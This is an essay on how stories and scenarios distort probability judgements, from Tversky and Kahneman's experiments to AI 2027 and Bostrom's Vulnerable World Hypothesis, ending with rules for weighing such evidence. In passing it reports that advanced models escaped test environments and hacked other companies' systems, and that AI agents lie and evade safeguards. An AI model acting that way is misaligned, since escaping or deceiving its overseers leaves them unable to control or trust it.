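Logic provides a standard in one kind of case, because two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Judging otherwise is called the *conjunction fallacy*. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested for it at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of their 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the superpowers would suspend relations. The results, published in 1983, include a similar test of 245 students.

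| Who | Outcome | Outcome alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspended relations (cause: an invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | A 30% fall in US oil consumption (cause: a jump in oil prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Students | A North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people (cause: a Californian earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

(These are geometric means, which a few very high guesses affect less than they would an ordinary average.)

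Each added cause can only lower the probability, yet each raised the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely the outcome would be *if* the cause happened, and that this higher figure raises their estimate. In another of their tests, which supports this explanation, 58 percent of students said a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29 percent made the corresponding mistake. The link between age and heart attacks therefore caused much of the error, and a scenario consists largely of such links.

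The wording of a question also affects how often people make such errors. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of them disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's own tests, 65 percent of students made the error when asked what percentage of men fitted each description, but only 25 percent did when asked how many men out of 100. But when Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, one of Gigerenzer's allies, ran experiments together in 2001, asking about frequencies was not enough to remove the error.

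Another objection to the Polish result is that it doesn't show which of the two averages was wrong. They can't both be right, but each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Poland had imposed martial law seven months earlier, and a forecaster who read about an invasion may have realised that one could plausibly lead to a break in relations. If a fully informed person would have put the chance of a break at 0.5 percent, the mistake would lie mainly with the forecasters who saw the plain question and didn't think of Poland.

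### Imagining an outcome

The right amount of belief change is easier to determine when people only imagine an outcome that an experimenter has picked for them. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine one of the candidates winning. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. The instruction each student received did not depend on which candidate was ahead, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and it should not have changed the students' expectations.

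Carroll's explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine it. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its wins and losses showed no effect. In both experiments, students who also had to explain the imagined event answered much like those who only imagined it.

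Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found in 1982 that imagining can also affect behaviour. They asked some householders to picture themselves enjoying cable television, and gave others only information about it. About 47 percent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 20 percent of the second.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman, Cialdini and two colleagues told students about a made-up disease. Students who imagined catching it thought they were more likely to get it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles. When the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver and a sense of disorientation, trying to imagine them made the disease seem less likely. For the same reason, an AI catastrophe with a recognisable villain may seem more likely than a gradual loss of control, whatever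 the real odds.

### Losing oneself in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, used a questionnaire to measure readers' absorption in a story, which they call *transportation*. In the first of four experiments, 97 students read nine pages about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed students gave higher estimates of how often stabbings happen. They also favoured tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, averaging 96 out of 120, compared with 87 for the less absorbed. That gap was only marginally significant, and it shrank to about 3 points in the next two experiments.

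Green and Brock tested whether people who already fear violence get more absorbed in stories about it. They recorded 50 students' opinions weeks before the students read the story, and these opinions did not predict absorption. In their fourth experiment, with 258 students and a different story, they gave some readers instructions that made absorption harder. Those readers ended up with beliefs less like the story's.

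Green and Brock also told some students that the murder story came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. The label made almost no difference to their absorption or their beliefs. This doesn't prove that people treat fiction as fact, because even one real murder is very weak evidence of how common stabbings are in a country of more than 250 million people. Sensible readers in either group should hardly have changed their estimates. The more worrying result is that beliefs varied with absorption, since absorbed and bored readers had read the same story.

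### False facts from fiction

The clearest evidence that fiction misleads people comes from questions with known answers. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave students short stories that contained true and false statements about the real world, then a general-knowledge test. The students used both kinds of statement in their answers. Rereading the stories strengthened the effect, and some students believed they had known the false answers before the experiment.

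People can pick up errors from stories even when they know the correct answer or have been warned. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) describes an experiment in which participants repeated errors from stories even on questions they had previously answered correctly and with the highest confidence. *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) reports that telling students beforehand that the stories contained errors did not reduce their reliance on them. Having students press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it.

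These experiments tested small facts, such as the name of a capital city, rather than forecasts. But a scenario mixes real background with invention, often in the same paragraph. Someone who read *AI 2027* a year ago might now half-remember that China merged its AI companies into a national project in 2026, which happened only in the story. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers make this mistake. Even a clear statement in the scenario's introduction that the events are hypothetical is unlikely to prevent it.

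### How large the effect is

Individual experiments can exaggerate an effect, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) summarises several. Compared with no message, stories moved beliefs towards the story's view, with an average correlation of 0.17. This means that the average person who read a story agreed with its view more strongly than roughly 63 percent of people who had not read it, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Health stories had a much smaller advantage over factual health messages, with a correlation of 0.06.

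Results also vary widely between studies. A reanalysis of the health studies found that the correlation in a future study could plausibly fall between −0.11 and 0.24. A campaigner who replaces an argument with a story therefore risks persuading fewer people.

Xu and colleagues saw this happen with a single story about two working parents in Denver who cannot find affordable childcare. It increased support for childcare policies among members of the public who had opposed them, but it made state legislators less willing to promote the policies, apparently because it put off Republicans who were already opposed. Xu and colleagues got inconsistent results when they tried to find out why. Participants found the story less absorbing than a plain argument in a large national sample, but more absorbing in a sample of 500 people recruited online. People who write AI scenarios often hope to reach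 politicians, and experiments on the public may be a poor guide to how politicians will react.

### Experiments on AI

Few experiments have tested stories about AI. Most of the recent ones used articles, headlines or short extracts, and none of those described here compared people who had read a full scenario like *AI 2027* with people who had not.

The closest test is a small survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which randomly assigned 111 AI experts one of four readings. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid scenario of the near future. Another was a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. The experts became slightly more worried on average, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey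 could easily have missed an effect of the usual size. One participant complained that a reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Members of the public seem easier to persuade. In an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they took a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society. They also had less faith in safety testing, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading, which may explain part of that change. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the articles' subject, was inconclusive. In other groups, Hou and colleagues found little difference between the effects of human-like and neutral descriptions of AI, so a text's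 claims about AI may matter more than how vividly it describes AI.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that stories of extinction distract people from present harms. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these results don't show what happens in institutions. A ministry with one budget may have to choose which risk to address, even though a reader can worry about both.

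The largest recent effects come from stories in which the reader is the main character. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write about living through an event. In one experiment, 1,007 Americans either wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training or did one of two other tasks. A similar experiment with 894 people was about a cyberattack on satellites. The table compares the personal story with an expert-written story on the same general subject, in standard deviations.

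| | How close the risk felt | Support for a policy response |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Satellite security | +0.38 | +0.54 |

The two risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but policy support rose much more for satellites than for science funding, where it was not significantly higher than among people who had used the system to write about something unrelated. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less divisive. Making a danger feel close evidently doesn't determine what people think the government should do about it.

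These studies show only that texts and stories can change attitudes within a single session. None of them can show that readers became too worried, because nobody knows how worried readers should be.

### Three scenarios with influential readers

Outside the laboratory, a few AI scenarios have reached powerful people. In *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, the journalist Pearl (2026) calls three of them a trend that "urgently needs to die".

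| Scenario | What is documented | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | US vice president JD Vance said he had read it | That it changed his views or American policy |
| "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" | Share prices dipped after Citrini Research published it | How much of the dip it caused |
| "Europe 2031" | Members of the European Parliament read it, and it informed unofficial British-German talks | That any government decided differently because of it |

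Vance mentioned *AI 2027* in an interview with the *New York Times* in May 2025. When asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The story may have made him take the danger more seriously, but he still raised the same objection that Bessent raised the following year.

Citrini's story, published in early 2026, is about AI putting office workers out of jobs. Pearl writes that it caused stocks to dip. That is plausible, but other news also moves share prices, so a dip after the story came out is weak evidence that the story caused it. An economist could test this better by checking whether the companies that suffer in the story fell further than similar companies it doesn't mention.

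Even if the story did cause the fall, investors may not have believed it. Like the investors in *Inadequate Equilibria* who avoided founders without red hair, they may have sold only because they expected others to take it seriously. Or the story may have contained a sound argument about which companies AI would hurt, in which case selling was reasonable. We can't tell from the fall in prices which of these explanations is right.

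"Europe 2031" follows a woman called Caroline, who fails to persuade Europe to build up its own AI industry in time. Its eight authors include AI researchers and investors. Pearl cites a *Guardian* report that the story fed "a feverish discussion" of technological independence around the G7 talks in June 2026. European politicians had been discussing that subject for years, so the story may have helped mainly by giving them a common example.

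Pearl argues that such stories mislead because their writers start from an apocalyptic ending and work backwards. *AI 2027*, however, says its race ending was written by working forwards. But Pearl's own experience fits the research on warnings. He once published a book of hypothetical scenarios and told readers not to base decisions on it, and some of them asked him for advice anyway.

### When a scenario becomes the evidence

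In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe and hurrying to brief members of Congress. The companies expected the catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, within six to twelve months. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that American debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years. Somebody invents a disaster, serious people rehearse for it, and the news media then treat both the scenario and those people's worry as evidence of the threat.

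Lawson cites an exercise, published by the research organisation RAND in 1996, in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its own neighbours. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He also thinks companies use such exercises as marketing and that appeals to fear often backfire.

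The circularity Lawson describes is a mistake. If a company invents an attack scenario and a newspaper reports that the company is worried about it, the scenario and the report give the reader one opinion, not two pieces of evidence. That opinion may deserve some weight because the company has seen its unreleased models, but it deserves less if the company stands to gain from voicing it, as with talk of a race with China.

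But the charge doesn't rule out the threat, because the scenarios are no longer the only reason to expect one. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the current debate followed revelations that advanced models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. Those intrusions show, independently of any story, that AI agents can break into real networks. The further claim that agents could cut off a country's power or water requires separate evidence.

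### Possibilities nobody pictures

People can also give an outcome too little weight because no story about it comes to mind. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people, including experienced mechanics, why a car might fail to start. Respondents gave "something other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine" an average probability of 22 percent when it was a single option, but a total of 44 percent when it was divided into specific faults, such as a defective ignition. The mechanics knew about ignitions, but they gave ignition faults less weight when nobody mentioned them.

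Experts on AI or diplomacy may do the same with "something else goes wrong". Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make this worse in one respect, because a plan usually succeeds in one way and can fail in many. Suppose a treaty could collapse for ten independent reasons, each with a 6 percent chance over ten years. A story about any one of them would look far-fetched, but the chance of at least one happening is about 46 percent. A single story in which the treaty holds, as in *AI 2040: Plan A*, is easy to follow and can make success seem more likely than it is. Stories about several different collapses would help correct that, even though each collapse is unlikely.

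Some dangers are hard to picture for other reasons. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. A personal story can supply that connection. In the experiments of Ashkinaze and colleagues, the stories mainly reduced the number of people who felt that an issue had very little to do with them. For satellites, at least, that feeling is usually mistaken, because people depend on them for navigation even if they never think about it.

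A vivid story can also change how bad an outcome seems without changing how likely it seems. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war and its aftermath in Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Lawson counts it among the things that changed Reagan's view of nuclear war, though it can't have been the only influence, since officials briefed him on the actual American war plan that autumn. The film contained no information about whether a war would happen, but a president may have seen the casualty estimates without grasping what they would mean, and a film can correct that.

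A story can be equally persuasive whether or not the reader was neglecting the danger. Someone who had never considered an AI takeover might reasonably raise their estimate of its probability from 0.1 percent to 2 percent after reading *AI 2027*. If the story is gripping enough, the same reader might raise it to 40 percent, and the increase would feel just as much like learning something. The car experiment suggests one reason for this, which is that dividing a possibility into vivid parts raises its estimated probability even if the original estimate was already high enough. A reader who has followed an AI takeover month by month, but has only a vague idea of how events might go well, has divided only the takeover into parts.

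## How can a reader work out how much a story supports a claim?

Someone whose fears have jumped after reading a gripping story can check them by taking the story apart. Seven steps do most of the work:

1. State the claim the story is meant to support, and say whether it concerns possibility, mechanism, likelihood, feasibility or value.
2. Rewrite the story as a list of premises.
3. Mark the premises that are true only because the author decided so.
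4. Change one premise at a time and see whether the conclusion survives.
5. Write the strongest story with the opposite conclusion.
6. Look for real cases of each disputed step.
7. Estimate a likelihood ratio for whatever the story still adds.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is a good case for readers to practise on. Bostrom tells a vivid story and draws drastic conclusions from it about surveillance and world government, and the paper has received many published replies. He also had AI partly in mind, and a footnote describes a leading developer who must either release an AI before it is safe or lose the lead to someone less careful.

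### A world of easy nuclear weapons

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilization that drew it, and nobody can put a ball back. To show what a black ball might be like, he rewrites the history of the atomic bomb. After Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, physicists found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Bostrom's version, a bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery.

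In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the imaginary Szilard tries to keep this secret, but he can't persuade colleagues to stay silent without telling them why. The government bans nuclear physics, and some of the banned students correctly guess the reason. After a few cities explode, the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot.

The story introduces his hypothesis that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at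 least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

### Five claims in one paper

| Claim | Kind | Bostrom's position |
|---|---|---|
| A discovery could put mass destruction within almost anyone's reach | Possibility | Asserts it |
| Continued invention will produce something that dangerous | Likelihood | Leaves it open, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false |
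| Near-total surveillance and strong global governance would prevent most such disasters | Mechanism | Argues for it |
| Governments could create both | Feasibility | Says little about the difficulties |
| The protection would be worth the risk of tyranny | Value | Declines to judge |

Critics and defenders of the paper often argue past each other because they have different rows of this table in mind. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, treat the paper as a warning of where unquestioned security thinking leads. They ask who would define the "humanity" that the measures Bostrom discusses are meant to protect, and whether a powerful few would pass off their own interests as everyone's. Defenders answer that Bostrom does not recommend the measures for the world as it is. He says the hypothesis provides a reason for them that is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable,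 and that other reasons may outweigh it.

Bostrom's defenders have read him correctly, but the question about power is still fair. He writes that his hypothesis would be satisfied if one dominant superpower could impose order on everyone else in an emergency.

### Changing the premises

| Premise | Where it comes from | A changed version |
|---|---|---|
| A simple device can destroy a city | Stipulated | Five people need a year to build one small bomb, and most cities probably survive |
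| Anyone can get the materials | Stipulated | The bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, as real ones do, and only nine states have any bombs |
| The secret gets out | Argued from how scientists behave | Szilard tells nobody, and someone else makes the discovery later |
| Some people would use the device | Argued from the variety of human motives | Hardly anyone wants to, and most cities survive |
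| No defence arrives in time | Stipulated | A cheap defence comes first, and the danger never begins |

Only the change to the secrecy premise leaves the conclusion intact. The premise about motives depends on how many people would use the weapon. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. To kill 15 percent of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, they would each have to kill 150,000 on average, which one bomb in a large city could do. At a rate of one in a billion, eight attackers would each have to kill 150 million. No city has that many people, so each attacker would need many bombs.

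Bostrom estimated that halving the number of potential attackers would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. If the number required is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on upwards, then a pool of 8,000 attackers covers about 3.9 of these tenfold ranges. A pool of 4,000 covers about 3.6, so halving the pool removes only about 8 percent of the risk. By this estimate, governments would gain little from concentrating on reducing the number of attackers, as the astronomer Milan Ćirković later proposed in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He would do it by opposing totalitarianism, which he thinks radicalises many of them.

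Ćirković also objects to the urn metaphor because it makes invention look random. A mechanic who knows how the parts of a car fit together does not check them blindly, and Ćirković thinks researchers could similarly map which technologies lead to which, then avoid the black balls. However, the map might be an information hazard. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) suggests that knowing what a catastrophic invention is may be almost enough to produce it.

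### Two opposing stories

Nielsen calls the story of easy nuclear weapons an intuition pump, and he calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that, even without new forms of government, humanity is extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes its destruction nearly inevitable. He used to assume this and now doubts it.

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues in detail for optimism even if black balls exist. He supposes that every dangerous technology has an antidote, as cheap and effective vaccines might be for engineered diseases. Faster research then shortens the wait for the antidote, and research on many fronts makes the two more likely to arrive together. If an urn contains only a black ball and its antidote, drawing one at a time gives a 50 percent chance that the black ball comes first, while drawing both at once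 removes the danger.

Drawing several balls at once helps much less when the urn is fuller. With 100 balls drawn ten at a time, the black ball and its antidote come out together only one time in eleven, so the chance that the black ball comes first falls from 50 percent to about 45 percent. Tabarrok's argument also depends on the antidote existing, which he infers from the great power and variety of technology. He and Bostrom make opposite assumptions about defences, and neither story can show which is right.

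In another opposing story, the danger is real but the remedy is also dangerous. Bostrom illustrates near-total surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that carries cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. In the opposing story, a government uses the tags to find and kill its critics. Maxwell Tabarrok points out that states have come closest to causing devastation on Bostrom's scale. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's.

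Bostrom acknowledges this danger and suggests a system that works only when several independent parties give permission. Nielsen wants researchers to try to design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees of liberty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions AI monitors with regularly wiped memories, but its open questions include the conditions under which surveillance could work, and for now all of these safeguards are also stipulated.

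### Real cases of the disputed steps

Real weapons have surprised experts before. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who knew explosives well, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also estimates that the electricity to match the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about \$50,000, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. These facts make it harder to rule out a cheap route to mass destruction, but they don't show that one exists. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is heading towards easy nuclear weapons.

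There is better evidence that some people would use such a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The cult had far more money and scientific training than an average person, so its low death toll also shows how much the difficulty of making weapons protects people.

Ćirković claims that totalitarianism radicalises many attackers, but his main illustration is fictional. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie invites aliens to invade Earth after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. Liu invented her choice, whereas Aum Shinrikyo, a real cult, recruited in democratic Japan. Aum's example doesn't refute a claim about *many* attackers, but it shows why Ćirković needs real examples.

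EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version of the argument for drastic remedies to Bertrand Russell, who told the House of Lords in 1945 that nuclear weapons would ruin the world's cities unless people abolished war. War continues, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon against a city since Nagasaki. Luck may explain much of this, but partial measures have at least lasted longer than Russell expected.

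Surveillance is becoming technically easier. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports tests in which ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance. But a government that can build a surveillance system must still persuade people to accept it and keep its own officials from abusing it.

Bostrom's main example for global governance is discouraging. Both superpowers knew during the Cold War that nuclear war could destroy them, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. He also cites a success, the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But industry could replace those chemicals at moderate cost, and no country depended on them for its defence.

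Timing makes the remedies even harder. Bostrom expects strong public support for surveillance after a few major cities have been destroyed. He also writes that a reliable system would take many years to build, while a new danger might give only hours or days of warning. Public support may therefore come too late for the system to work. He suggests that societies might instead drift into total surveillance because it is convenient, but a system that developed this way might lack the safeguards he wants.

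### What the story itself adds

The last step is to estimate a likelihood ratio for the story alone, without the arguments and real cases. The percentages here only illustrate how likely a careful author would be to write a story this coherent.

| Claim | If true | If false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discovery could make mass destruction easy | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Future research will lead to such a discovery | 60% | 60% | 1 |
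| Only near-total surveillance would then prevent disaster | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Governments could build such surveillance and control it | 60% | 60% | 1 |

As with the treaty story, the possibility claim gains the most. Its ratio is still only 2, because glass, metal and a battery do not actually make a bomb. Nielsen's case breaks no known law of nature. He imagines a planet where fire is unknown, with magnesium sands under a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Once its inhabitants understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could set the whole surface alight. He has only roughly checked the chemistry, but if it is right, his case is better evidence for the possibility claim than Bostrom's.

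A reader who gave the possibility claim a 50 percent chance would raise that to 67 percent after reading Bostrom's story. If the reader also saw a 20 percent chance that governments could create Bostrom's remedies, the story wouldn't change that estimate.

The Cold War might lower that figure. Suppose such limited disarmament had a 40 percent chance of happening if governments are capable of strong global governance and an 80 percent chance if they are not. The ratio of these chances is 0.5, which lowers the figure from 20 percent to about 11 percent. Bostrom cites the Cold War to show that the world should not count on cooperating at the last minute, but it is also evidence that the world may be unable to cooperate in advance.

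### What policy should admit as evidence

A private reader can reasonably change their mind over evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, but courts refuse to consider some evidence of that strength, such as rumours about where the defendant was on the night of the crime. In *Science and speculation*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) compares science to a court in this respect. Both exclude some good evidence because strict rules help people agree on a few facts despite their biases and interests. These rules also cause delays. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

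The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, want governments to apply a strict standard to AI. They don't mind if companies or individuals use forecasts of extinction. A government, however, uses its power to limit people's freedom, so it owes them a justification that they could not reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability:

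- Past cases can supply it, as they do for car insurance, but nothing like human extinction from AI has happened before.
- A reliable theory can supply it, as physics helps to do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI.
- A forecaster can rely on judgement, but judgements vary enormously. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among expert forecasters.

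A forecaster's record hardly measures skill at judging very small risks, so a good record isn't enough to show which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but her habit affects only about one forecast in a hundred and worsens her score very little each time. They calculate that detecting the difference between the two forecasters would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

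Cotra worries far more about AI than they do, but has some sympathy with their argument. She expects that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully. Stories add to this problem because if a good story were enough to change the law, every interest group would commission one, and the groups with the best storytellers would get the laws they wanted.

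Cotra also thinks these strict standards have a serious chance of getting people killed, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. In a 2025 randomised trial, METR found that AI tools from early that year slowed some programmers down. When it tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to do their usual tasks without AI. Cotra still hopes for a consensus in time, partly because researchers now have thousands of public examples of AI agents that lie and evade safeguards, and no longer have to imagine them.

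One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty applies to the essay's own claims too. The essay says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about something that has never happened. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also do good if it is high.

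A reader and a government can use the same evidence, but they need different thresholds for acting on it. A reader who worries too much about AI does little harm to others, while a government that makes the same mistake can harm everyone. This is a reason to demand more evidence for policies that are burdensome or irreversible. Waiting is also a policy choice, so governments need some way to act before the evidence is conclusive.

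### When a cheap precaution is worth taking

A standard cost-benefit rule shows when an unlikely danger justifies action. Let *p* be the chance of the disaster, *r* the share of that risk the precaution removes, *L* the loss if the disaster happens and *C* the full cost of the precaution, including any harm it does. The precaution is worth taking if:

> p × r × L > C

Suppose a disaster halves world output for ten years, which is close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If output is normally about \$100 trillion a year, the loss is \$500 trillion. The table shows the most that a precaution would be worth if it removed a tenth of the risk.

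| Chance of the disaster within ten years | Expected loss | Worth paying each year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | \$5 trillion | \$50 billion |
| 0.01% | \$50 billion | \$500 million |

Bostrom lists several modest measures, such as checking the staff of certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone. If a measure like this removed a tenth of the risk for less than \$500 million a year, two people whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 100 could both support it without settling whether the story that first worried one of them was likely.

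The Panopticon fails this test at both probabilities. Bostrom suggests that it might cost just under 1 percent of world output, or nearly \$10 trillion over ten years, which is more than the expected loss even if it removed all the risk. He thinks savings from lower crime might cover this, so the cost alone may not rule the system out. But if it prevented a 1 percent risk of devastation and created a 1 percent risk of equally deadly tyranny, it would not reduce expected deaths.

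The rule breaks down if *L* is infinite, because then any story with a probability above zero justifies any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Even if *L* is finite, acting on a thousand unlikely stories that each justified spending \$500 million a year would cost \$500 billion a year. A precaution is easier to defend if it protects against many dangers and there is no equally plausible story in which it causes the disaster.

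Narayanan and Kapoor's test is stricter, since they want policies that are worthwhile even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Monitoring disease outbreaks passes because it also helps against natural epidemics. Research on monitoring devices for an AI treaty may come close to passing, because governments could use some of the devices to track smuggled chips.
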